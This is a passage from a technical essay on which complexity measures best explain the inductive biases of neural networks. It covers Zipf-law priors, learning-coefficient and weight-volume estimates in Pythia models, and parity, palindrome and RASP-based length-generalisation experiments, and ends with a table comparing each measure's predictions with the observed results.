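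Ranking by eigenvalue covers every function, smooth or not, so it no longer leaves the choice open. However, the eigenvalues come from the network and need not follow frequency. Removing the threshold terms from Basri's two-layer network makes the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upwards zero, so the network cannot represent those waves. In one test, such a network matched 51 points from $\cos 3\theta$ using only even frequencies, and its output between the points was badly wrong. The same network can learn $\cos 4\theta$, although it is rougher than $\cos 3\theta$ by any general measure of smoothness.

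## The case for a measure specific to each network

Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way. A fully connected network with independent, identically distributed random weights treats all pixels alike, so a function $f$ and its shuffled version $f'$ have the same probability. In a convolutional network, which applies small filters to neighbouring pixels, the two probabilities generally differ because the shuffle separates neighbouring pixels. A complexity measure that depends on the function alone therefore cannot match both networks. It must either give $f$ and $f'$ the same value, which misses the difference in the convolutional network, or give them different values, which predicts a difference that does not exist in the fully connected one.

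So no measure of functions alone can match $P(f)$ exactly in both networks. The alternative is to let each network define its own measure. A function is then simple for a network if many settings of the weights produce it, and its complexity is

$$C_{net}(f) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)}.$$

$C_{net}$ is the code length from the coding argument before rounding up, and it is infinite for a function that the network cannot compute. On this view, program length, circuit size and smoothness are rough approximations to $C_{net}$, and how accurate each one is depends on the architecture.

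### One curve, different orders

In chapter 5 of his thesis, Mingard compares the priors of many kinds of network on ordinary data. He picks $m$ inputs from a dataset, where $m$ is 20 or 100, and treats each way of labelling them with 0s and 1s as a function. He then draws random weights $10^8$ times and ranks the functions by how often they appear. The systems include a fully connected network on pictures of clothes, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10, a transformer, a graph neural network on scientific publications, and a kernel method on MNIST.

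Apart from the few most common functions, all of these priors follow Zipf's law, which originally described how often people use different words:

$$P(f) \approx \frac{C}{\text{rank}(f)}.$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues had found the same curve for seven-bit functions, and Mingard and colleagues had found it at higher ranks in small networks with at most one hidden layer. With 20 inputs there are only about a million functions, so Mingard's samples cover nearly the whole curve, and the law holds almost to the end. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ functions, and he can check those too rare to sample only indirectly. They affect the constant $C$, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. The measured $C$ agrees with $\text{rank}^{-1}$, and it would be about seven times as large if the probabilities fell as $\text{rank}^{-1.1}$.

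According to Mingard, the order of the functions along the curve differs between a fully connected network, a convolutional network and ResNet18 (a residual network with 18 layers) on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. He attributes the networks' differences in performance to these differences in order.

The curve shows how much more probable some functions are than others, and the order shows which functions are the most probable. The curve tells us little about the order. Suppose we have a network that classifies well, and we toss a coin once for every possible input, then always flip the network's answer on the inputs that came up heads. Each function is replaced by a different one with the same probability, so the curve doesn't change. But the most probable functions now look random, and the network would fail on any ordinary task.

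Mingard has a less contrived example. In a very wide and very deep network, the outputs for any two different inputs can end up with the same correlation $\rho$, however similar or different the inputs are. If $\rho = 1/2$, the number of 1s among the $m$ labels is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $m$, as in the perceptron theorem described earlier. A labelling with $k$ ones then has probability

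$$P(f) = \frac{1}{(m+1)\binom{m}{k}}.$$

For $m = 20$, this probability is 1/21 if all the labels are 0, 1/420 if there is a single 1, and about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ if there are ten. These values form a staircase that roughly follows Zipf's law when plotted against rank. The prior contains no information about the inputs, so after training the learner makes the same prediction for every new input, based only on the share of 1s it has seen.

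Mingard therefore calls Zipf's law necessary for good learning but not sufficient. To argue that it is necessary, he considers a Bayesian learner whose prior falls as $\text{rank}^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, as in the chaotic tanh networks described earlier, the learner keeps making errors even if the functions are ranked by their similarity to the target, which is the best possible order. By his formula, a learner with $\alpha = 0.8$ that has seen half of a very large set of inputs gets at least 5% of the other half wrong. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the learner underfits many targets.

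The curve is also weak evidence for description length. *Zipf's law and L. Levin's probability distributions* (2013) derives it for words from a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity. By the same argument, if there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, each with probability about $2^{-K}$, then a function's rank is about $2^K$ and its probability is about 1 divided by its rank. But *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) shows that the same law appears under mild conditions whenever a few hidden causes shape many observations, and identifies such causes in language, recordings of neurons and amino acid sequences. Mingard uses this mechanism to explain the curve in very wide networks.

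A difference in order doesn't by itself rule out a useful common measure. Two networks could order thousands of neighbouring functions differently and still both rank simple functions far above random ones. But if two networks have the same curve, a stronger overall prior bias can't explain why one gets better results. The advantage has to come from the order of the functions or from training, and a measure that gives both networks the same order can't explain an advantage that comes from the order.

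### Volume in a network with two weights

When outputs are real numbers, the probability that random weights compute a given function exactly is usually zero. Instead, one can measure the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$, introduced in the first section, describes how quickly this volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does.

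Consider a network with one input $x$ and two weights, $a$ and $b$, that computes $f(x) = ab^2x$. Let both weights range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be $(ab^2 - c)^2$, where $c$ is the slope of the target. For $c = 0$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $|a|b^2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $|b|$ is below $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, every value of $a$ satisfies this. If it is larger, $|a|$ can be at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/b^2$. As a share of all the weights, the volume is therefore

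$$V_0(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/4} + \int_{\varepsilon^{1/4}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{b^2}\,db = 2\varepsilon^{1/4} - \varepsilon^{1/2}.$$

For $c = 1/2$, the good weights form a thin band around the curve $ab^2 = 1/2$, and a similar calculation gives $V_{1/2}(\varepsilon) \approx 0.41\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in the leading term, so it is 1/4 for the function with slope 0 and 1/2 for the function with slope 1/2.

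At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the flat function takes up 19% of the weight space and the sloping one 0.41%. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the shares fall to 2.0% and 0.0041%, so a code based on volume uses about 6 bits for the flat function and about 15 for the sloping one.

The network $f(x) = (\tfrac{1}{2} + ab^2)x$ has the same weights, but slope 1/2 now has $\lambda = 1/4$ and slope 0 has $\lambda = 1/2$. In a network with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, both functions have $\lambda = 1/2$. Skalse has called it a type error to describe a function as having a low coefficient, since the coefficient also depends on the network.

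### Estimating the coefficient in language models

Nobody can work out such an integral for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, they repeatedly take a small gradient step and add random noise. In theory, this visits each nearby setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right),$$

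where $L$ is the loss, $n\beta$ controls how strongly the samples avoid high losses, and $\gamma$ keeps them close to $w^*$. If the volume grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ and the pull towards $w^*$ is negligible, the samples' average loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$ above that of the trained model. Multiplying the measured difference by $n\beta$ therefore gives an estimate of $\lambda$.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to compression. They consider a sender who first transmits a model and then uses it to encode $n$ examples. If the network can represent the true distribution, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal one by about $\lambda \log n$. As in the coding argument, models that take up more weight space get shorter words. For a network with $d$ weights and no redundancy, $\lambda$ would be $d/2$. They also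 argue, less formally, that storing the weights without raising the loss by more than $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per weight.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the checkpoints ran from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. They rounded all the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. In each model, this number rose with the estimated coefficient. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight-line fit accounted for at least 98% of the variation.

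Other ways of compressing the models gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but in the largest model the relation levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight produced the expected trend, while adding noise of the same size to every weight produced a more complicated one, perhaps because the weights change in size during training.

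The close fit is limited evidence, because both quantities rise steadily during training in most of the models. Plotting the required precision against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. A stronger test would compare models with the same amount of training and the same loss but different coefficients.

The absolute values are also hard to believe, because the estimates are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. In the formula above, a coefficient of 500 in the largest model would add almost nothing to the bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues list this among several serious problems with current estimates. Another is that the results depend on $\beta$, although in theory they should not. The researchers set $n\beta$ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model's. That is a very large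 increase for a language model, whereas $\lambda$ is defined in the limit of tiny increases. For these reasons, they compare estimates only within one model under the same settings.

### Measuring the volume itself

The exponent alone does not determine the volume of a region, since a region can shrink slowly and still be tiny at the tolerance one cares about. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to measure the volume directly. Their local volume is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights land in a region around the trained network where the outputs stay nearly the same. "Nearly the same" means an average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

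Their method starts at the trained weights, picks random directions, and measures how far the weights can move in each before the network's behaviour changes too much. The volume depends on the average of this distance raised to the power $n$, where $n$ is now the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends just 1% further counts about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much, so the average is dominated by rare directions that an ordinary sample misses. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions in which the region is likely to extend far, using information that the optimiser Adam, a variant of SGD, collects during training. Their estimates are still best read as lower bounds, because they may be far too low, while the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$.

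For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That corresponds to a description of 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is longer than a file that stores every weight as a 32-bit number. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate or the distribution of initial weights is a poor code for trained ones. The estimate also covers only one region of weight space, while a network with 128 interchangeable hidden units has $128!$ copies of the same function, about $4 \times 10^{215}$, at different places in that space. Local volume is therefore not exactly $P(f)$, but a factor of $10^{215}$ is negligible at these magnitudes.

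Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by also training it to make errors on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse. As they had predicted, the poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Early in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, when that network began to overfit. A large volume can also mean that a network has not learned much yet. In the Pythia model, too, the volume shrank throughout training.

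This is better evidence than the Pythia compression curves, because the two networks differ in how well they generalise and not just in how long they have trained. But it involves one architecture and one dataset, and it compares regions around trained networks, so it doesn't test whether SGD reaches functions in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues tested that with many thousands of training runs, which a later section discusses.

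The two methods disagree about the exponent. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the permitted divergence, the volume grew roughly as the divergence to the power $n/2$, which is the rate for a network with no redundancy. That exponent is about 15 million for the 31-million-weight Pythia model, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the gap arises because they measure changes in behaviour rather than in training loss, or because the Gaussian distribution of initial weights cuts off the flat directions. Until someone resolves this, it is hard to use either number as the complexity of a large network.

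### Does the measure explain the bias?

$C_{net}$ matches $P(f)$ by construction, like a programming language chosen to fit the network. It would be just as accurate for the network with randomly flipped answers, so it can't explain why real networks do well on real tasks.

Skalse made a similar criticism of singular learning theory, whose theorems relate $\lambda$ to the behaviour of a Bayesian learner for a very wide class of models. He described a polynomial-fitting model that satisfies the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly from a small amount of data, because the functions with low $\lambda$ are not the ones we would consider simple. Similarly, in the two-weight example, one version of the network favours slope 0 and the other slope 1/2. The theory applies equally to both and does not indicate which version suits the data people actually have.

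A defender of the theory answered by separating two puzzles: how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do. He thought the theory came close to solving the first. It gives the expected error of a Bayesian learner after $n$ examples as roughly

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the solution itself and $\nu$ is another quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. With a million weights and 10,000 examples, the term $\lambda/n$ would be 50 if $\lambda$ were half the number of weights, but only 0.01 if $\lambda$ were 100. So the number of weights need not matter. He conceded that the second puzzle remains open, because the theory has few exact results about neural networks. In his view, it still reduces the puzzle to a more definite question: why are $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ small for neural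 networks on natural data?

Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and nontrivial. But he found the first puzzle less mysterious than the defender did, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and can still learn. He thought studying the parameter-function map was a more promising way to address the second. The defender accepted that some people had come away from introductions to the theory believing it solved the second puzzle, and thought its main value for now was in understanding abrupt changes during learning.

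For a Bayesian learner, the theory makes a definite prediction about such changes. As Urdshals and colleagues explain, the total code length for a solution with loss $L$ on $n$ examples is about $nL + \lambda \ln n$, and the learner favors the solution with the shorter total. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 20$. The first has the shorter total up to about 9,100 examples, and the second does after that. Experiments with SGD have found similar trade-offs, but the theory does not yet explain them.

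Another participant called the polynomial example pathological and expected low $\lambda$ and low Kolmogorov complexity to go together in practice. Skalse agreed with both points but objected that the mathematics does not imply the connection, so it must come from additional facts about networks. The other participant's example of a Bayesian learner that preferred a solution with one hidden unit to a solution with two suggests one such fact. When a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. A function that needs fewer units therefore leaves more weights free, which tends to lower its $\lambda$. This reasoning uses the network's layered structure, which the general theory leaves out, and suggests a measure close to circuit size.

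## What networks do where the measures disagree

For most functions, the choice of measure hardly matters. A constant function is simple by every measure, and a typical random function is complex. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews many definitions of simplicity and expects them to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. Choosing between the measures therefore requires such functions.

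### Why random samples cannot decide

Suppose someone draws functions of seven bits uniformly at random and compares how well each measure predicts a network's behaviour. Their average sensitivity has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, so nearly all the functions lie between 3 and 4. Parity, at 7, is about 21 standard deviations from the mean, and no feasible sample would contain it.

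Drawing random weights, like drawing random functions, rarely produces a function on which the measures disagree. Most of the functions it produces give one output far more often than the other, and are simple by every measure. Occasionally it produces an irregular one, which is complex by every measure. For the discrete two-layer networks described earlier, Mingard calculates that parity of four bits has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, roughly 700,000 times less than under a uniform choice among functions. It never appeared in his $10^8$ draws. In the same samples, $P(f)$ followed DNF length more closely than it followed Lempel-Ziv complexity on three and four bits, but this is to be expected because the networks were built to be DNF formulas.

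A useful test needs training data that fit at least two rules, where different measures rank different rules as simplest and the rules give different outputs on the test inputs. The difference in complexity should also be large, because a change of programming language can reverse the order of two programs whose lengths differ by only a few bits. Researchers also have to check that the network fitted its training data, since otherwise a low test score may only show that training was too short.

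### Parity of seven bits

Parity of seven bits looks like a good candidate for a function on which the measures disagree. It has a one-line program and a circuit of six XOR gates, and its truth table is the start of the very regular Thue–Morse sequence. But its average sensitivity is 7 and its shortest DNF has 64 terms with seven variables each, both the maximum for seven bits.

But seven input bits are too few to test description length fairly. Lempel-Ziv splits parity's truth table into 13 pieces whether it is read forwards or backwards, which gives a complexity of 91. That is about half the maximum and more than four times the value for copying the first bit. The program `sum(x)%2` has eight characters, or 64 bits in ordinary text, which is no shorter than a list of the labels for 64 training examples.

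Mingard's discrete networks failed on this parity, and their predictions got worse with more data. He explains this with a four-bit example, where a learner sees inputs in counting order and picks the function with the smallest weight norm. The truth table of four-bit parity is 0110 1001 1001 0110. After the first four inputs, the simplest function that fits is parity of the last two bits, which repeats 0110 and gets 4 of the remaining 12 outputs right. After eight inputs, it is parity of the last three bits, which repeats 01101001 and gets all eight remaining outputs wrong.

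In this example, the leading bit is 0 in all of the first eight inputs, so the learner has no evidence that it matters. The experiments used random training sets, where this doesn't happen, but parity is still hard to infer from similar inputs. Each input has seven neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and under parity they all have the opposite label. If 96 of the 128 inputs are in the training set, an unseen input has about five neighbours there on average, so a learner that goes by similar inputs will usually be wrong.

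A preference for short formulas leads to the same mistake. In a DNF formula, the term for a training input labelled 1 can drop a variable if the input that differs only in that variable is unseen. This shortens the formula but labels the unseen input 1, when its true label is 0. Smoothness and DNF length therefore both predict the failure, so the result can't distinguish between them.

### Parity of half the bits

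Paren's experiments give a clearer separation. The inputs are strings of $d$ random bits, and the label is the parity of half of them. The network must learn which half. Paren trained three-layer fully connected networks and small three-block transformers, using variants of the Adam optimiser.

With $d = 16$ and 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network reached perfect test accuracy after seeing at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. The hidden parity covers eight bits, so its average sensitivity is 8, the same as for a typical random function of 16 bits. A function that outputs 1 on the training inputs labelled 1 and 0 everywhere else also fits the training data, and its average sensitivity is below 2, so a learner that always chose the least sensitive function that fit the training data would not have found the parity.

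Description length correctly predicts success here, by a wide margin. Specifying which input bits count takes only 16 bits, and the rest of the program is short, whereas listing the labels takes 8,000 bits. Circuit size also predicts success, because the parity needs only seven XOR gates. So does DNF length, because the parity of eight bits has a DNF with 1,024 variable appearances, while a formula that lists the training inputs labelled 1 could need around 60,000. On seven bits, as described earlier, this last comparison went the other way.

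Description length fits the limits of learning less well. The fully connected network reliably learned parities up to $d = 16$ from 8,000 examples and up to $d = 22$ from 80,000. Going from 16 to 22 makes the program that computes parity only a few bits longer, but the shortest DNF grows from 1,024 to 11,264, about the same factor as the amount of data. With only two data points, this match could be a coincidence.

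Another explanation is that parity is hard to find, whatever its complexity. For uniformly random inputs, the label is uncorrelated with any proper subset of the relevant bits, so a learner that has found seven of eight relevant bits gets no sign that it is close. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 and 705,432 ways to choose 11 out of 22. Paren cites earlier work in which standard networks learned the parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits after about $n^{O(k)}$ training steps, with an abrupt improvement at the end.

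If the inputs are not uniform, the difficulty can disappear. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a gradient-based algorithm learns the parity of $\log n$ bits under most product distributions, in which the bits are independent but need not be balanced. To see why balance matters, code the bits as −1 and +1 and let each have mean $\mu$. The covariance between the parity of $k$ bits and any one of them is

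$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2).$$

For balanced bits this is zero whenever $k$ is at least 2. With $\mu = 1/2$ and $k = 5$ it is about 0.05, which a learner can detect from a few thousand examples. The function is the same in both cases, with the same program, circuit and DNF, so a measure that ignores the input distribution cannot account for the change.

The transformers in Paren's experiments also had trouble that no complexity measure predicts. When limited to 10,000 training steps, they did best with 8,000 examples. At $d = 18$ and 2,400 examples, they fitted 99% of the training data but scored only 54% on the test. With 80,000 examples, they scored 51% even on the training data. When every batch was new, they failed for all parities above $d = 10$. With 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, they learned the $d = 18$ parity perfectly from the 80,000 examples. The transformers trained on 2,400 examples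 failed to generalise, but the other failures came from slow training. Test scores alone would not have shown this difference.

Paren also added noise by mislabelling some examples. The transformers did better than the fully connected networks with noise but worse on large parities. This suggests that the two architectures have different biases, although the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and regularisation.

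### Identity and the bit that never varies

Skalse's identity example has the same weakness as learning parity in counting order, because one input bit never varies in training. The training numbers are all odd, so their last bit is always 1, and always outputting 1 for that bit fits them as well as copying it does. A network that does this gets even numbers wrong, but it would have been right if the true function had been "copy the number, but set the last bit to 1".

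Most measures favour the constant, which has lower average sensitivity, lower degree, lower entropy and a shorter DNF. The two functions tie on circuit size. Only program length favours copying, and only slightly, since in many programming languages the two functions are `x` and `x|1`. The failure that Skalse described is therefore weak evidence against description length, and it doesn't help to choose among the other measures.

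The outcome may even depend on how the bits are coded. Suppose a simplified network's last output is 1 when $w x_n + b$ is positive, where $x_n$ is the last input bit and $w$ and $b$ start at zero. Since $x_n$ is always 1 in training, every step changes $w$ and $b$ by the same amount, and they end up equal and positive. If the bits are coded as 0 and 1, an even number has $x_n = 0$ and gives $b$, which is positive, so the network outputs 1. If they are coded as −1 and +1, an even number has $x_n = -1$ and gives $b - w = 0$, which favors neither output.

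Skalse made the same point about training on numbers within a limited range, where the leading bits may never vary. But if every bit varies in training, the identity function doesn't distinguish the measures either, because copying a bit is simple according to all of them.

A related experiment distinguishes between some of the measures. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained a transformer on the AND of 20 bits. Half the training examples had only 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1. In the test, the 0 appeared only among those five bits, so a network that had learned to ignore them would wrongly answer 1 every time. The transformer got every test example right.

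Zhou and colleagues compared this result with a theory that networks learn the function of lowest Fourier degree that fits the training data. AND of 15 bits has degree 15 and AND of 20 bits has degree 20, so the theory wrongly predicts that the transformer will ignore the last five bits. Circuit size and DNF length lead to the same wrong prediction. Description length correctly predicts that the transformer will use all 20 bits, because a program for the AND of all the bits is slightly shorter than one that stops after the fifteenth.

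Average sensitivity also predicts the transformer's behaviour, although it belongs to the same family as degree. The AND of $m$ bits outputs 1 on a fraction $2^{-m}$ of inputs and has an average sensitivity of $2m/2^m$, which is about 0.0009 for 15 bits and 0.00004 for 20. The AND of all 20 bits is smoother by this measure because it outputs 0 on even more of the inputs. "Smoothness" is therefore too vague to give a prediction unless the measure is specified.

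According to Zhou and colleagues, the result does not hold for fully connected networks. A transformer can search all positions for a 0 in a single attention step and would need an additional mechanism to exclude some of them, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each position. The two architectures therefore generalize differently from the same training data, so no measure that depends only on the function can correctly describe the bias of both.

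### Palindromes

Skalse's other example, recognising palindromes, is simple by most measures. Only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits are palindromes, so the entropy is very low and the average sensitivity is only about 0.04. The program is short and, as noted earlier, a circuit with XOR gates is small. The DNF is also short if negating the whole formula is allowed. A string is not a palindrome when some pair of mirrored bits differs, and each of the ten pairs contributes two terms with two variables, for a total of 40 variable appearances. Only the Fourier degree is high, at 20.

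If networks really do badly on palindromes, this is evidence against nearly every measure, so it does little to help us choose between them. Their accuracy depends on the choice of examples. On random strings, a network that always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time. If half the examples are palindromes, the network has to detect them. Flipping any bit of a palindrome changes the answer, so the average sensitivity over this mix is about 10, compared with 0.04 over random strings. It isn't clear which situation Skalse had in mind.

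### Repeated procedures

Repeating a simple procedure many times should produce a function with a short description but a large circuit, but many such procedures have shortcuts. Computing the parity of a string one bit at a time takes $n$ steps, while a tree of XOR gates computes it in about $\log_2 n$ layers. Repetition also tends to make a function sensitive. If each step mixes neighbouring bits, a small change to the input can spread until it affects the whole output. A network that fails on such a task might have too few layers or be biased against sensitive functions.

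A better test would be to follow pointers through a list of 1,000 entries, each of which gives the address of another entry. The task is to find the entry reached after 20 moves from a fixed starting point. A program can do this with a short loop. At most 20 of the 1,000 entries affect the answer for any given list, so changing a random entry rarely changes the answer. But a straightforward circuit needs a separate look-up for each move. If the task became much harder for networks as the number of moves grew, neither program length nor sensitivity to random changes would easily explain it.

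Experiments with looped networks have so far mostly tested inputs longer than those seen in training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat the same layers more times for longer problems. On tasks such as copying, parity and addition, they generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods. This fits the theorems about looped networks discussed earlier.

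### Short programs for a transformer

Inputs longer than any in training are a demanding test because the training data do not constrain the answers. The section on smoothness described a function that computes majority on inputs of up to 30 bits and is constant on longer ones. Whether networks learn such functions depends on which continuation of a rule their bias favors.

Zhou and colleagues proposed to answer this with RASP-L, a restricted version of the transformer programming language RASP. Each line of a RASP-L program either does the same thing at every position or gathers information from earlier positions, as attention does. Each line fits into at most one transformer layer. Programs have no loops or branches, and numbers must be small. The only arithmetic allowed on positions is comparing them and moving to the next or previous one.

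They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. The solution has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The length of a RASP-L program is also a description length, but in a language that reflects how the network computes. A rule that changes at position 30 is easy to write in Python but harder to write in RASP-L.

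In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four had short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. On all four, the models also did well on inputs longer than those in training. A model trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The other three tasks were addition, parity, and copying a string with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, the models did no better than chance once the inputs were five or more symbols longer than in training.

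The two copying tasks are particularly useful for comparing the measures because the same program solves both in an ordinary language such as Python. If no symbol repeats, the transformer can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and output the one that follows. If symbols repeat, there may be several matches, so the transformer has to keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow. The experiments showed a large difference between the tasks, although program length in Python predicts none.

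One objection is that Zhou and colleagues designed the restrictions with learnability in mind, and they admit that some may seem contrived. They also couldn't compute the shortest RASP-L program for a task, so they judged tasks by whether they could write a simple one. Better evidence comes from changes they made to tasks after the language was fixed. For example, reversing the digits in addition makes the RASP-L program much shorter, because each carry depends on the output digit just written. With markers to help match up the digits, models trained on reversed sums of a little over 40 digits mostly solved 50-digit ones, even with the longest possible carries. Models trained on the usual order failed on those carries unless the training set contained many more long ones.

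*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a function with a short program is easy to learn. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, so the right one may be hard to find even if its program is short. The paper also gives a reason to expect that some ordinary transformer can learn parity. If the transformer mostly ignores positions, its first layer roughly averages the inputs, and the average determines the number of 1s. Paren's transformers did learn parities at a fixed length, which is compatible with Zhou's conjecture because the conjecture concerns longer inputs.

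### C-RASP and the tests of 2026

Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP (Counting RASP), which has a precise mathematical definition. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition and compare the counts. Majority takes one comparison, between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. Parity depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, which comparisons between counts don't determine.

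*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that this kind of language can guarantee success for an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers transformers that handle inputs up to length $n$, keeps those that match the target on all inputs up to length $n/2$, and picks one with nearly the smallest penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a term that discourages attention between distant positions.

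The learner's choices will be correct up to length $n$, once $n is large enough, if a single idealised transformer can compute the target at every length. That transformer must use positions only through repeating patterns and short distances. The reason is roughly that only finitely many underlying algorithms keep the penalty below a fixed limit, and longer training inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones. C-RASP programs describe many of the functions that meet the condition.

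Actual training does not minimise this penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialisation tends to keep the term for distant positions small, so ordinary training may have a similar bias. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses the extension C\*-RASP, which also covers tasks whose set of symbols grows. The paper's guarantee also concerns an idealised learner.

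The theorem also leaves open how long the training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP in general, even for programs with two layers. For transformers with fixed precision, they prove that an exponential bound exists and is the best possible. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a class for quantitative predictions. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) nevertheless calls C-RASP the most predictive notion available, and obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the compressed length of strings.

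The experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) support using C-RASP to sort tasks by whether transformers generalise to longer inputs. They use regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading. Transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. They stayed accurate on languages within C-RASP, but on languages outside it their accuracy consistently fell as the strings got longer. The pattern held for different random starting points.

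Description length in an ordinary programming language doesn't easily explain these results, because any small state machine has a short program there. The results fit better with description length in a language suited to the architecture. But C-RASP membership is a yes-or-no property, so it can't rank two functions that are both in the class or both outside it, and it gives no prediction for unseen inputs of the same length as the training data.

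### Writing out the steps

Writing out intermediate steps, as described earlier, gives a transformer a loop and makes parity easier to learn. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it also helps with strings longer than those in the training data. Their model listed the 1s in the string and wrote "even" or "odd" after each. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit strings, as were all models trained on strings of up to 40 bits.

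Extra steps help only if each one is easy. When the model had to find the most frequent symbol through a worked solution that required sorting, it learned more slowly and generalized less well to longer inputs than when it answered directly. The worked solution needed a longer RASP-L program than the original task. Complexity should therefore be measured for each step the network has to learn, as with the sensitivity results for transformers described earlier.

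The failures on parity and addition also come from small models that were trained from scratch and answer in one pass. In 2023 large language models were unreliable on such tasks without careful prompting, but we can't infer from this how current models perform, because they commonly write out many steps before they answer. These experiments don't rule out that a model that can write out steps could solve parity.

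### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares what each measure predicts if the network learns the simplest function that fits its training data. The row on remainders refers to the experiment by Teney and colleagues in the section on smoothness. No measure matches every outcome. DNF length matches the reported results for fully connected networks wherever it makes a prediction, but there are only three such tests, and one used networks designed to be DNF formulas.

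| Test | Program length | Circuit size | DNF length | Average sensitivity | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 7 bits, up to 96 examples | Unclear at this size | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure in discrete two-layer networks |
| Parity of 8 out of 16 bits, 8,000 examples | Success | Success | Success | Failure | Success in fully connected networks and transformers |
| Identity, odd numbers only: last output bit | Copy, by a few bits | Tie | Always 1 | Always 1 | Unreliable copying, according to Skalse; no figures |
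| Palindromes of 20 bits | Success | Success | Success | Success on random strings | Poor, according to Skalse; no figures |
| AND of 20 bits, last five always 1 in training | Uses all bits | Ignores last five | Ignores last five | Uses all bits | Transformer uses all bits; fully connected networks do not |
| Remainder after division by $M$, with $M$ falling from 10 to 4 | No change | $M = 4$ easiest | No clear prediction | Harder | Harder for a ReLU network |
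| Most frequent symbol, longer strings | Success | No prediction | No prediction | Failure | Success in transformers |
| Parity, longer strings, one pass | Success | No prediction | No prediction | Failure | Failure in transformers |
| Parity, longer strings, written steps | Success | Success, if counted per step | No prediction | Success, if counted per step | Success in transformers |

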